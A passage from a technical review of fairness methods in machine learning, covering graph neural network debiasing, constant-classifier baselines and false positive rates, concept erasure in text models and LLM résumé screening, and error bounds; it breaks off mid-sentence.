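Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information* (2026), point out that people who disclose a sensitive attribute are often unrepresentative. In a male-dominated field such as software engineering, men may be more willing to state their gender than women are. A model trained on those who disclose may be wrong about the rest.

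They also warn that a model trained both to predict the attribute and to reduce the parity gap can lower the measured gap just by changing its predictions of the attribute. In the example of the ten loan applicants, the lender approves four of five men and two of five women. If the model classifies D, an approved man, as a woman and H, a rejected woman, as a man, then three of the five applicants classified as men and three of the five classified as women are approved. The measured gap falls from 40 points to zero, although no decision has changed.

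The FGLISA method learns two sets of hidden variables for each person, one for information related to the protected attribute and one for everything else. It infers missing attributes only from the first set. To keep the sets separate, it minimises the largest correlation that any transformation of one can have with any transformation of the other. This is stricter than the zero covariance that FairSAD's mask aims for, which can still leave everyone's gender identifiable. However, FGLISA has to estimate that largest correlation with networks trained on opposing objectives, which brings back the instability that also affected FairVGNN.

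*Grad2Fair* does not use the protected attribute. It first trains a model only on the people it is most confident about, which exaggerates any bias. For each person this model misclassifies, it measures how sharply the error changes with the person's features, then trains a new model that gives more weight to those with the sharpest changes. On German, these measurements differ clearly between misclassified men and women. On Pokec-z, the measurements for people from different regions overlap completely before the bias is exaggerated, which is why the method includes that step. Because it removes no features, it avoids the main objection to masking. But it gives extra weight to people who are hard to classify, whatever their group, so it can narrow the gap only where most of them belong to the disadvantaged group.

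## Low fairness gaps that come from approving almost everyone

On the German credit graph, every team that retrained FairVGNN found that it nearly closed the parity gap. But a classifier that approves every applicant has no parity gap, and no opportunity gap because everyone who would repay gets a loan. A small gap is therefore of little use unless the model can still tell good applicants from bad ones. Accuracy and F1 are poor measures of that ability when most labels are positive.

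### What a constant classifier scores

If a share $\pi$ of people have positive labels, a classifier that approves everyone is right about exactly those people, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi, \qquad F1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

Approving everyone gives an accuracy of 70.0% and an F1 of 82.4% on German, where 70% of labels are positive. On Credit, where 78% are positive, it gives an accuracy of 78.0% and an F1 of 87.6%.

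The comparison below sets Wang and colleagues' published results for GIN beside these two formulas and adds estimated false positive rates. They do not compare FairVGNN with a constant classifier or report false positive rates themselves.

| Graph | Model | Accuracy | F1 | Parity gap | False positive rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | approve everyone | 70.0% | 82.4% | 0 | 100% |
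| German | unmodified GIN | 73.8% | 82.8% | 13.6 | 63% |
| German | FairVGNN with GIN | 70.16% | 82.40% | 0.4 | 99% |
| Credit | approve everyone | 78.0% | 87.6% | 0 | 100% |
| Credit | unmodified GIN | 74.0% | 82.3% | 14.5 | 38% |
| Credit | FairVGNN with GIN | 78.18% | 87.44% | 2.9 | 90% |

The estimates are possible because accuracy, F1 and the base rate together determine every kind of error. The true positives, as a share of all people, are

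$$TP = \frac{F1\,(1-\text{accuracy})}{2\,(1-F1)}$$

On the German dataset, FairVGNN correctly approves 69.9% of applicants, which is nearly all of the 70% who are good risks. It misclassifies 29.8% of applicants, and almost all of them must be bad risks that it approved. Only 30% of applicants are bad risks, so the false positive rate is about 99%.

With the other two encoders, FairVGNN's estimates are 95% and 93% on German, and 82% (GCN) and 66% (GraphSAGE) on Credit. GraphSAGE on Credit is the clearest exception to the pattern, since its 79.9% accuracy is well above what approving everyone would give. On German, the large fall in the parity gap seems to come mainly from approving nearly everyone.

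Researchers rarely compare fairness methods with a constant classifier. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, found only four publications that did, whereas 254 of 308 experiments compared a fairness method with the original model.

### False positive rates on Credit and Pokec

In November 2025, Ye and colleagues measured false positive rates directly. They retrained seven fairness methods alongside an unmodified GCN and their own method, FairGSE. These are some of the results on Credit:

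| Method | AUC | False positive rate | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GCN | 74.1% | 46.0% | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| FairVGNN | 70.8% | 90.7% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| FairSIN | 72.0% | 99.8% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| FairGSE | 74.5% | 41.5% | 5.1 | 3.4 |

All five methods with a parity gap below 5 points had a false positive rate above 70%. FairSIN, which adds features typical of neighbours in the other group, had an accuracy of 77.9% and an F1 of 87.6%, the same as a classifier that approves everyone. Ye and colleagues used the settings each method's developers recommend, but FairSIN's developers had not tested it on Credit, so better settings might exist for that graph.

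These measurements also let us check the estimates above. The formula, applied to the accuracy and F1 that Ye and colleagues report, gives false positive rates of 45% for GCN, 100% for FairSIN and 41% for FairGSE, all within one percentage point of the measured values. It is off by four or five points for two other methods, and it fails for a third method, whose accuracy varied widely between runs. The estimates can therefore distinguish 60% from 95%, but not 93% from 95%.

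The paper prints the same figure, 70.79% ± 0.90, for both FairVGNN's accuracy and its AUC on Credit. The accuracy is more likely to be the mistake. With a false positive rate of 90.7%, that accuracy would mean that FairVGNN approved 88% of the people with positive labels and 91% of those with negative labels. A model with an AUC of about 71% ranks people reasonably well, so it is unlikely to do worse than chance at its cutoff.

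The other flaw is that the paper appears to reverse the positive label on Credit. Its introduction describes FairSIN as classifying nearly all customers as defaulters, but FairSIN almost certainly predicted that nearly everyone would pay, and so missed almost every defaulter. The introduction describes the same kind of error on German, where false positives are customers with poor credit whom the model classifies as reliable.

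Skewed labels make the problem worse, but it can occur without them. On Pokec-z, where 54% of labels are positive, FairVGNN had an accuracy of 62.0% and a false positive rate of 59%, compared with 69.6% and 28% for the unmodified GCN. The parity gap widened from 2.28 points to 2.95. The false positive rate had a standard deviation of 27 points, so some runs probably approved nearly everyone while others behaved normally.

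Despite the failure, F1 fell only from 70.0% to 69.0%. Approving everyone on Pokec-z would give an F1 of 70.1%, as good as the unmodified GCN's, because correct rejections don't count toward F1. FairVGNN did much better on Pokec-n. It lost 1.2 points of accuracy, its false positive rate rose by only three points, and the parity gap narrowed from 1.7 points to 0.9.

### FairGSE's remedy

FairGSE changes the graph instead of the features. It gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during training to maximise *two-dimensional structural entropy*. This entropy is larger when people within each group have similar total edge weights, and when more of the weight lies on edges between groups. Propagation then mixes more information across groups. Another loss keeps each person's representation similar in the original and reweighted graphs, to limit how much of the original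 structure is lost.

Ye and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why this should limit false positives. For any classifier trained on the representations, they state that

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{r}{1+r} + \sqrt{2\,(H^{\max} - H)}$$

where $r$ is the share of negative labels, $H$ is the structural entropy and $H^{\max}$ its highest possible value. This can't be true. On Credit, $r$ is 0.22, so at maximum entropy no classifier could have a false positive rate above 18%. Yet a classifier that has learned to approve everyone has a rate of 100% on any graph.

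The case for FairGSE therefore depends on its experiments, which are encouraging. On Credit, it narrowed the parity gap by 9.5 points and lost 0.6 points of accuracy, with no increase in false positives. When Ye and colleagues removed the edge reweighting, the gaps stayed small but the false positive rate rose sharply, which supports the idea that reweighting helps the model keep rejecting people.

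The tradeoff is a larger parity gap, which on Credit is 5.1 points for FairGSE, ten times FairSIN's. Giving more weight to the loss that compares the two graphs generally made FairGSE fairer, but eventually raised its false positive rate as well. The paper's headline result is a 39% reduction in false positives compared with the best existing methods. This matches the comparison with FairVGNN on Pokec-n, where the rate fell from 30.4% to 18.5%, but two other methods already had rates of about 19% on that graph.

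### Chance-level AUC on German

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme failure in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*. They tested many methods on the German data with age as the protected attribute, linking each person to the ten people most similar to them. In their test set, 71.2% of labels are positive.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | Parity gap |
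|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGNN | 71.2% | 83.2% | 50.0% | 0 |
| NIFTY | 71.2% | 83.2% | 50.0% | 0 |
| FairDrop (deletes edges) | 71.2% | 83.2% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 71.2% | 83.2% | 77.1% | 0 |
| GraphSAGE | 28.8% | 0% | 49.0% | 0 |
| XGBoost | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.1% | 11.7 |

The three fair graph methods approved everyone, so their parity gap was zero. Their AUC of exactly 50% means they ranked applicants by risk no better than chance. GraphSAGE, which has no fairness component, also had a parity gap of zero because it rejected everyone.

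Pérez-Peralta and colleagues acknowledge that most models, including several of their own, "collapse to the mode", predicting the most common label for everyone. They suggest that the dataset is the obstacle, perhaps because its graph is artificial. The graph is a more plausible cause than the rest of the data, since XGBoost does not use it and predicts much better from the same features. The rule for choosing models also did not guard against collapse, because it selected the most accurate model with a parity gap below 20 points on held-out data, and a constant classifier always meets that limit.

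Averaging across datasets can hide such failures. FairGNN's average parity gap over the study's five datasets is 5.2 points, but it would be 6.5 without German, where the gap is zero.

### How AUC can stay high when everyone is approved

FairVGNN's AUC on German was about 72%, so its problem differs from FairGNN's in the table above. It is closer to that of logistic regression, which ranked people well, with an AUC of 77.1%, but scored all of them above the cutoff.

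This is possible because AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff. In the example of ten loan applicants, AUC stayed at 92% even when the lender approved everyone.

Skewed labels make near-universal approval more likely. If the features are uninformative, a model does best by giving everyone a score equal to the base rate, which is 0.7 on German. A model rejects someone only when the features lower that person's score from 0.7 to below the usual cutoff of 0.5, so weakening the features' influence pushes predictions towards approval.

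Strong weight clamping might lower the fairness gap by making the model approve almost everyone. Many classifiers add up the contributions of the features on a log-odds scale. Suppose a model starts at 0.85, which is a score of 0.7, and approves applicants who score above 0.5. If an applicant's features contribute −2, the total is −1.15, a score of 0.24, and the model rejects them. If clamping cuts every contribution to a quarter, the total is 0.35, a score of 0.59, and the model approves them. The order of applicants doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same.

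This is only a hypothesis. FairVGNN's final layer has no limit on its weights, so it could enlarge the contributions again. It might not fully restore them, because it trains for only 5 or 10 steps in each round before the next clamp.

Wang and colleagues' ablation tests of FairVGNN give some support to the idea that low fairness gaps come from approving almost everyone. With GIN, adding the clamp to the masks lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 70.2% on German and from 80.0% to 78.2% on Credit, closer to the accuracy of a classifier that approves everyone. The table shows estimated false positive rates for all the versions, averaged over the three encoders.

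| Version | German | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62% | 38% |
| No masks or clamp | 81% | 46% |
| Clamp only | 89% | 59% |
| Masks only | 93% | 72% |
| Masks and clamp | 95% | 79% |

Clamping raised the approval rate on both graphs, but masking raised it more, and adversarial training raised it the most on German. All three weaken the evidence that could lead to a rejection. With GraphSAGE on Credit, adding the clamp to the masks slightly lowered the estimated approval rate. Clamping therefore probably contributes to the high approval rates but isn't the main cause. A direct test would vary only the clamping limit $\epsilon$ and record the approval rate.

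### Tests that expose the problem

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. It is 50% for any constant classifier, whatever the base rate. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) describes the same property geometrically, placing constant classifiers on the line where the false positive and false negative rates add up to 1.

The estimates above imply that FairVGNN with GIN lowered balanced accuracy from 63% to 50% on German and from 70% to 54% on Credit. But ordinary accuracy on Credit rose by four points.

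Some researchers already report suitable measures. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) uses both balanced accuracy and the share of each class correctly predicted in its tests on skewed labels. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied 11 performance measures to 17 fairness methods for tabular data. The methods significantly lowered performance in 42% to 66% of cases, depending on the measure, so a study that reports only one or two measures can easily miss a loss.

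The false positive rate is informative even when a model is far from giving everyone the same prediction. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) found that two methods with similar accuracy and fairness on the Adult dataset had false positive rates of about 13% and 7%. A report needs to give the false negative rate as well, because a model that rejects everyone has no false positives.

A fairness method should also do better than approving people at random. Fairea, a benchmarking tool described in *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023), builds a baseline by randomly changing some of the original model's predictions. If it changes them all to approvals, the parity gap and balanced accuracy's margin above 50% shrink in the same proportion. For example, setting a random half of the predictions to approval halves both.

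On Credit with GIN, approving about 80% of people at random and using the unmodified model for the rest would reduce the gap from 14.5 points to 2.9. Balanced accuracy would be about 54%, the same as the estimate for FairVGNN. With GraphSAGE, FairVGNN's estimated balanced accuracy is 63%, compared with the 56% that random approvals would give at the same gap.

The most direct test is to compare gaps at equal approval rates. *Reranking individuals* (2024) argues that predicted labels are unsuitable for comparing fairness methods, partly because the methods approve different shares of people. When a model rejects almost no one, its gap must be small. If a bank rejects 0.5% of applicants and the smaller group makes up 30% of all applicants, the parity gap can't exceed 1.7 points, even if every rejected applicant belongs to that group.

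A developer makes the comparison by moving each model's cutoff until all the models approve the same share of people, then measuring the gaps. If the lender that approved all ten applicants can afford only six loans and gives them to the longest-employed, the gap returns to the original 40 points, because approving everyone hid the bias in the ranking without reducing it.

How much this matters depends on whether favourable decisions are limited. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) compares overall selection rates to check whether a method increases the demand for resources, but notes that some tasks, such as predicting reoffending, may have no fixed limit on favourable decisions. Where there is no limit, approving more people can be a legitimate way to narrow a gap, provided that the false positive rate is also reported, to show what share of the people who should have been refused were approved.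 A lender with a fixed budget has to choose among applicants, so it needs to know the gap at the approval rate it can afford.

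## Masking gender and race in models that read text

The words in a résumé often reveal the writer's gender, even though there is no gender column to delete. A developer can delete the most obvious words, such as names and pronouns, before a model reads the text. The developer can also let the model read everything and remove the gender information from the model's internal representation.

### Deleting names and pronouns

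De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested the effect of deleting gender indicators from 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which states the occupation. They then repeated the training after also deleting first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs".

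For each occupation, they measured the signed opportunity gap, which is the difference between the shares of women and men whom the classifier labelled correctly. On the full text, the simplest classifier, which only registers which words occur, correctly labelled 71% of male surgeons but 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it labelled correctly, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would see a smaller share of women than the data contain.

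The gaps tended to favour whichever gender was more common in the occupation. The table shows the correlation between the gap and the share of women.

| Classifier | Full text | Names and pronouns deleted |
|---|---|---|
| List of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Deletion narrowed the gaps, and accuracy stayed "roughly the same". De-Arteaga and colleagues plot the gaps but don't give an average. The correlations don't show how much the gaps shrank, because halving every gap would leave the correlation unchanged. Some gaps were still very large after deletion.

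The biographies also still revealed gender. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, a classifier predicted gender from the remaining words with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the neural network gave "women" more weight when it had no pronouns. Too many words correlate with gender for a developer to delete them all.

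### Projecting out a direction

A neural network represents a text as a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. If the points for men and women have different averages, the line from one average to the other gives a direction that tracks gender. Let $u$ be an arrow of length 1 in that direction. The dot product $h \cdot u$ measures how far a representation $h$ extends along it, and projection subtracts that part:

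$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

In an invented example with two numbers per person, the women average (5, 4) and the men (8, 8). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $u$ is (0.6, 0.8). For the first woman below, $h \cdot u$ is 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.2. Subtracting 6.2 times $u$ from her numbers, (9, 1), leaves (5.28, −3.96).

| Person | Original | After projection | After moving to the midpoint |
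|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | (9, 1) | (5.28, −3.96) | (10.5, 3) |
| Woman 2 | (1, 7) | (−2.72, 2.04) | (2.5, 9) |
| Man 1 | (12, 5) | (5.28, −3.96) | (10.5, 3) |
| Man 2 | (4, 11) | (−2.72, 2.04) | (2.5, 9) |

Each woman now has the same representation as one of the men, but the two women still differ from each other. The last column shows *affine editing*, which sets everyone's position along $u$ to the midpoint between the groups (8.7 here) instead of zero. This removes the same difference between the groups but keeps the numbers closer to those the network normally processes.

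Masking a column is the special case of projection where $u$ points along one axis. With $u$ = (0, 1), projection sets the second number to zero. That would not remove the gender difference here, because the first number still averages 5 for women and 8 for men. Masking both numbers would leave nothing, whereas projection can remove one combination of them and keep the other combination.

Unlike a column, a direction has no label that people can inspect, and a developer has to estimate it from examples with known group membership. If the men in those examples also have more work experience, the direction will partly track experience, and projection will remove some information about experience too. Using pairs of texts that differ only in the name avoids this problem. Once the developer has the direction, projection doesn't require a new applicant's gender, whereas linear decorrelation of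 table columns does.

### Recovering the erased attribute

*LEACE* (2023) describes a more careful version of projection that makes the smallest possible change while equalising the groups' averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as

$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The formula rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out, projects out the direction that separates the groups, and reverses the rescaling. If the numbers already have that form and average zero, this is ordinary projection, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

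After this edit, a linear classifier can't predict the attribute better than a constant guess, at least by the usual measures of error. But a nonlinear classifier may still recover the attribute, as it can after linear decorrelation.

An older method repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict gender and projects out the direction it uses. In *Null It Out* (2020), which applied this to BERT representations of the biographies, the correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.88 to 0.47. The drop was larger than De-Arteaga and colleagues obtained by deleting words, though they used a different model. *Shielded Representations* (2023) found that the repeated projections also made occupation predictions worse, possibly because each round removes another dimension.

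Nonlinear methods hide gender better. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of nonlinear classifier guessed gender from the edited biographies with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy in predicting occupation was still 73% to 75%.

Even so, men and women can have equal averages across the whole dataset but differ within an occupation, and the opportunity gap depends on the differences within occupations. For example, one of the internal numbers might be 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and 0 for male nurses and female surgeons. If the four groups are the same size, men and women have the same average, so linear erasure changes nothing. Yet anyone who knows a person's occupation can tell their gender from that number. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological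 Representations* (2026) confirms on real data that hiding an attribute overall often fails to hide it within each class.

Erasure can also remove too much. If 90% of nurses and 10% of surgeons are women, a number that only distinguishes nurses from surgeons has a different average for men and women. Equalising the averages would make the number worse at distinguishing the two occupations, even though men and women in the same occupation get the same value. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore requires equal averages only within each class, which here means each occupation.

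### Language models that screen résumés

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied affine editing to large language models that decide whom to interview. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, so any gap in interview rates comes from those changes.

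Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another warned against favouring or disadvantaging any group. In a simple setting, the average gaps between Black and White candidates were below 2 points for the four open models tested. The researchers then made the setting more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from the careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

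The table shows the average gap over the four instructions, with Meta as the employer. Positive numbers mean the gap is in favour of Black candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Gap, simple setting | Gap, realistic setting | Gap after editing | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
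| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 7 to 9 points in the same realistic setting. Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women.

The instructions failed partly because their effect depended on the rest of the prompt. With Mistral, the gap was 4 points after the warning against favouring any group and 15 points after an instruction to check for hidden assumptions. Asking commercial models to reason briefly before answering reduced the gaps to below 4 points, but they rose back to between 5 and 8 when the prompt also required the top 10%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

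These results don't show whether the instructions reduced the gaps in the realistic setting, because every version compared included an instruction. An instruction against discrimination might even push a model towards favouring Black candidates.

### What the internal edit did

Karvonen and Marks estimated the directions from a separate set of invented decision scenarios. At each layer of the network, they:

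1. averaged the internal numbers for each group;
2. took the difference between the averages, divided each entry by that number's standard deviation, and rescaled the result to length 1;
3. moved every representation to the midpoint along this direction, for every word the model reads.

They did this for race and gender together. Simply setting the position to zero had made the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

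The edit also worked when the clue to race was a college, which deleting names would not have removed. Mistral's interview rate was 7.6 points higher for résumés that listed membership of an alumni network from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, than for those that listed one from Georgetown or Emory. After the edit, it was 1 point lower.

As written, however, the formula doesn't fully equalise the groups' averages. If the averages differ by (3, 4) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, dividing by the standard deviations changes the direction from (3, 4) to (3, 2). Moving everyone to the midpoint along the new direction then leaves about a third of the original difference. The edit therefore lacks the guarantee that LEACE offers, and the argument for using it depends on the measured interview rates.

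Those rates are encouraging, but they are averages over the four instructions, and some of the individual gaps are larger. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points, up from 3.6 before editing.

The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. Karvonen and Marks attribute this mainly to the correction of bias, which fits Mistral's results: its interview rate fell from 46% to 33% for Black candidates and stayed at about 33% for White candidates. But removing bias alone should not raise the rates for both groups, as happened with Gemma-3 12B, whose rate rose from 59% to 67% for Black candidates and from 48% to 67% for White candidates. When General Motors was the employer and the prompt asked for the top 10%, the edited model accepted 74% of candidates, up from 59%.

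The edited models score only slightly lower on MMLU, which suggests they keep most of their general ability. However, the study can't measure how accurately they choose good employees, because the résumés have no correct label.

### Later audits and other edits

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in the same direction. It tested seven models on résumés from the same collection and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and Black candidates. The models' reasoning mostly didn't mention these influences, though it did cite race or gender in many other tests.

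Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. The models released since 2024 either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names by at most 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. The prompts contained no instruction against bias, so such instructions can't be the only reason models favour Black candidates. They also didn't describe company culture, which may be why the gaps were smaller than in the realistic setting.

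Unlike the two audits, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested an internal edit. Their paper, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used two small models and invented applicants to universities and jobs. They searched for a set of directions in the representation such that editing along them changed the decision in the same way as changing the applicant's name. For Gemma 2B, this set took up 500 of the representation's 2,048 dimensions.

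The bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, measures how much decisions on the same application vary with the race suggested by the name. Replacing the race component with its average across applicants lowered Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 on admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 on hiring. Projecting out the race component lowered the admissions score further, to 2.6, but made the model reject every applicant on hiring. Instructing Gemma not to discriminate raised its hiring score to 20.3.

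The averaging method also failed when the application was written as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, and the acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. Karvonen and Marks found that their directions transferred much better from invented scenarios to real résumés. They used larger models and removed only one direction per attribute at each layer, which probably disturbed the models less, but no one has tested these differences separately.

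### When race is mixed with useful information

Medical notes are a harder case because race can correlate with clinically relevant facts. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as thousands of features, few of them active at once, in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black was active on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine use and incarceration.

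Setting this feature to zero worked well on a simple task, inventing patients with cocaine abuse. It cut the share of Gemma-2 2B's invented patients who were Black from 88% to 46%, while asking the model to avoid stereotypes cut it to 64%. But on five more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes, removing seven to nine race features barely changed the answers. An instruction to ignore race significantly reduced the racial difference in answers on four of the five tasks, the opposite of what happened with the résumés.

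Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is mixed with clinical concepts in these tasks, so removing more of it could also remove information that doctors need. For example, high blood pressure during pregnancy is more common among Black patients, and forcing equal rates of positive predictions could stop a model from using relevant symptoms. They therefore try to remove race only where it is irrelevant, which is harder than removing it everywhere.

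Removing information about race may increase bias in some settings. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama 3 models to pair the words "black" and "white" with positive and negative words. Safety training made the models more likely to treat the two words as colours instead of races, and the larger model went from pairing "black" with the negative word in 64% of cases to 91%. In a smaller model, inserting activations from a prompt about race reduced this rate from 97% to 71%, where 50% would be unbiased.

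This is only weak evidence against erasing race in hiring, because a model that reads "black" as a colour may be reproducing associations with darkness rather than views about people. When the prompts used names typical of Black and White people, the safety-trained model chose the biased pairing in only 38.5% of cases.

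## What decides how much accuracy is lost

Methods for weakening proxies differ widely in how much accuracy they lose. Some of this variation comes from the data and how strictly the developer enforces fairness, and some comes only from how researchers measure the loss.

### The cases side by side

The table compares eleven results, one of which is new. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) trained a neural network to predict income on the Adult dataset while training a discriminator to predict gender from the network's last hidden layer.

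| Method and data | What it masks or limits | When it needs the protected attribute | Utility | Parity gap | False positives checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Adult | three proxy columns | never | accuracy 85.6% → 80.1% | 8.9 → 7.1 | no |
| FairRF, Adult | correlation of predictions with the same columns | never | accuracy 85.6% → 83.2% | 8.9 → 6.6 | no |
| Linear decorrelation with TabPFN, Alabama census | linear correlation with gender | training and decisions | accuracy 80.8% → 81.4% | 14.2 → 26.8 | no |
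| Adversarial training, Adult | gender information in the representation | training | accuracy 84.3% → 83.4% | 18.9 → 3.2 | no |
| Masking by p-value, Pokec-n | features correlated with region | training | accuracy 66.2% → 64.3% | 6.5 → 2.3 | no |
| Fixed mask with GCN, German | gender and three proxies | training | AUC 74.1% → 72.8% | 35.2 → 8.3 | no |
| FairVGNN with GIN, German | learned mask and clamped weights | training | AUC 72.7% → 71.7% | 13.6 → 0.4 | no (estimate: 63% → 99%) |
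| FairVGNN with GCN, Credit, retrained by Ye and colleagues | learned mask and clamped weights | training | AUC 74.1% → 70.8% | 14.6 → 3.1 | yes (46% → 91%) |
| Clamp added to adversarial training, average over three graphs | first-layer weights | training | AUC 78.6% → 78.1% | 7.2 → 5.0 | no |
| Deleting names and pronouns, biographies | gendered words | never | accuracy "roughly the same" | not measured | no |
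| Editing Mistral's representation, résumés | directions for race and gender | estimating the directions | MMLU score −0.1 | 11.6 → −0.6 (race) | impossible without correct labels |

The utility figures use different measures, so the table is not a ranking. Only Ye and colleagues measured the false positive rate.

The methods that don't need the protected attribute barely reduced the parity gap, probably because there is no way to check which information to remove without it. But access to the attribute is not enough, since linear decorrelation uses it and still widened the parity gap when used with TabPFN.

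Comparing a model's parity gap with the difference in base rates is more useful. On German, the base rates of men and women differ by about 7 points, so a perfect predictor would have a gap of about 7 points. The unmodified GCN had a gap of 35, most of which could disappear without any loss of accuracy. On Adult, the base rates differ by 19.7 points and the unmodified network had a gap of 18.9, which is about what a perfect predictor would have. Closing that gap means contradicting some of the labels.

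The German results are also a poor guide to discrimination by sex. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, left this dataset out of their tests partly because errors in its coding make it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. FairVGNN may therefore have equalised approvals between two groups that don't correspond to men and women. The coding errors don't invalidate German as a test of the algorithm.

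### A lower bound for the parity gap

When base rates differ, a small parity gap forces any classifier to make errors. Let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the two groups' base rates, $p_0$ and $p_1$ their approval rates, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ their error rates. Suppose a lender wrongly rejects a share $r_0$ of group 0 and wrongly approves a share $a_0$. Its approval rate for the group is then $p_0 = b_0 - r_0 + a_0$, so

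$$|b_0 - p_0| = |r_0 - a_0| \le r_0 + a_0 = e_0$$

The same holds for group 1. The distance between the two base rates can't be longer than a route that passes through both approval rates:

$$|b_0 - b_1| \le |b_0 - p_0| + |p_0 - p_1| + |p_1 - b_1| \le e_0 + \Delta_{SP} + e_1$$

Subtracting the parity gap from both sides gives the bound that Zhao and Gordon prove:

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |b_0 - b_1| - \Delta_{SP}$$

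With base rates of 0.7 and 0.5 and a parity gap of 0.05, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. A lender with perfect information could achieve this minimum by approving 70% of the first group and 65% of the second. It would make no errors in the first group and wrongly approve 15% of the second. Approving 62.5% and 57.5% instead would give each group an error rate of 7.5%.

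The bound applies to every classifier, whatever features it uses, so no mask or clamp can avoid it. But it sets a minimum only for the sum of the groups' error rates, regardless of group size, so overall accuracy can stay high even when a minority loses a lot of accuracy. In the example, the overall error rate is at least 7.5% if the groups are equally large. If the second group makes up only 10% of applicants and all the errors fall on it, the overall error rate can be as low as 1.5%, even though the group's own error rate is 15%.

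Zhao and Gordon varied the discriminator's weight in their experiment on the Adult dataset. The last column shows the bound applied to their results. All values except accuracy are in percentage points.

| Weight of the discriminator | Accuracy | Parity gap | Sum of error rates | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.3% | 18.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 19.0 | 27.8 | 0.7 |
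| 1 | 83.8% | 11.3 | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 79.9% | 2.8 | 36.0 | 16.9 |

The lower bound rose by almost 16 points between no discriminator and a discriminator weight of 5, but the actual sum of error rates rose by only 2. The bound limits the total error, not the extra error from making a model fairer, and this network already made more errors than the bound requires. The bound matters more for very accurate models. On the Twitter graph of athletes, for example, a model with no parity gap would have error rates that add up to more than 85 points.

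Raising the discriminator's weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. The bound barely changed, so it can't explain this drop in accuracy. A heavily weighted discriminator probably also removes information that has little to do with the parity gap.

### Why some gaps are cheaper to close

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, calculate the extra loss from the people whose decisions change. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that someone with features $x$ has a positive label. The most accurate classifier approves people for whom $\eta(x)$ is above 0.5. If a fairness requirement changes some of these decisions, their result implies that the expected loss of accuracy is

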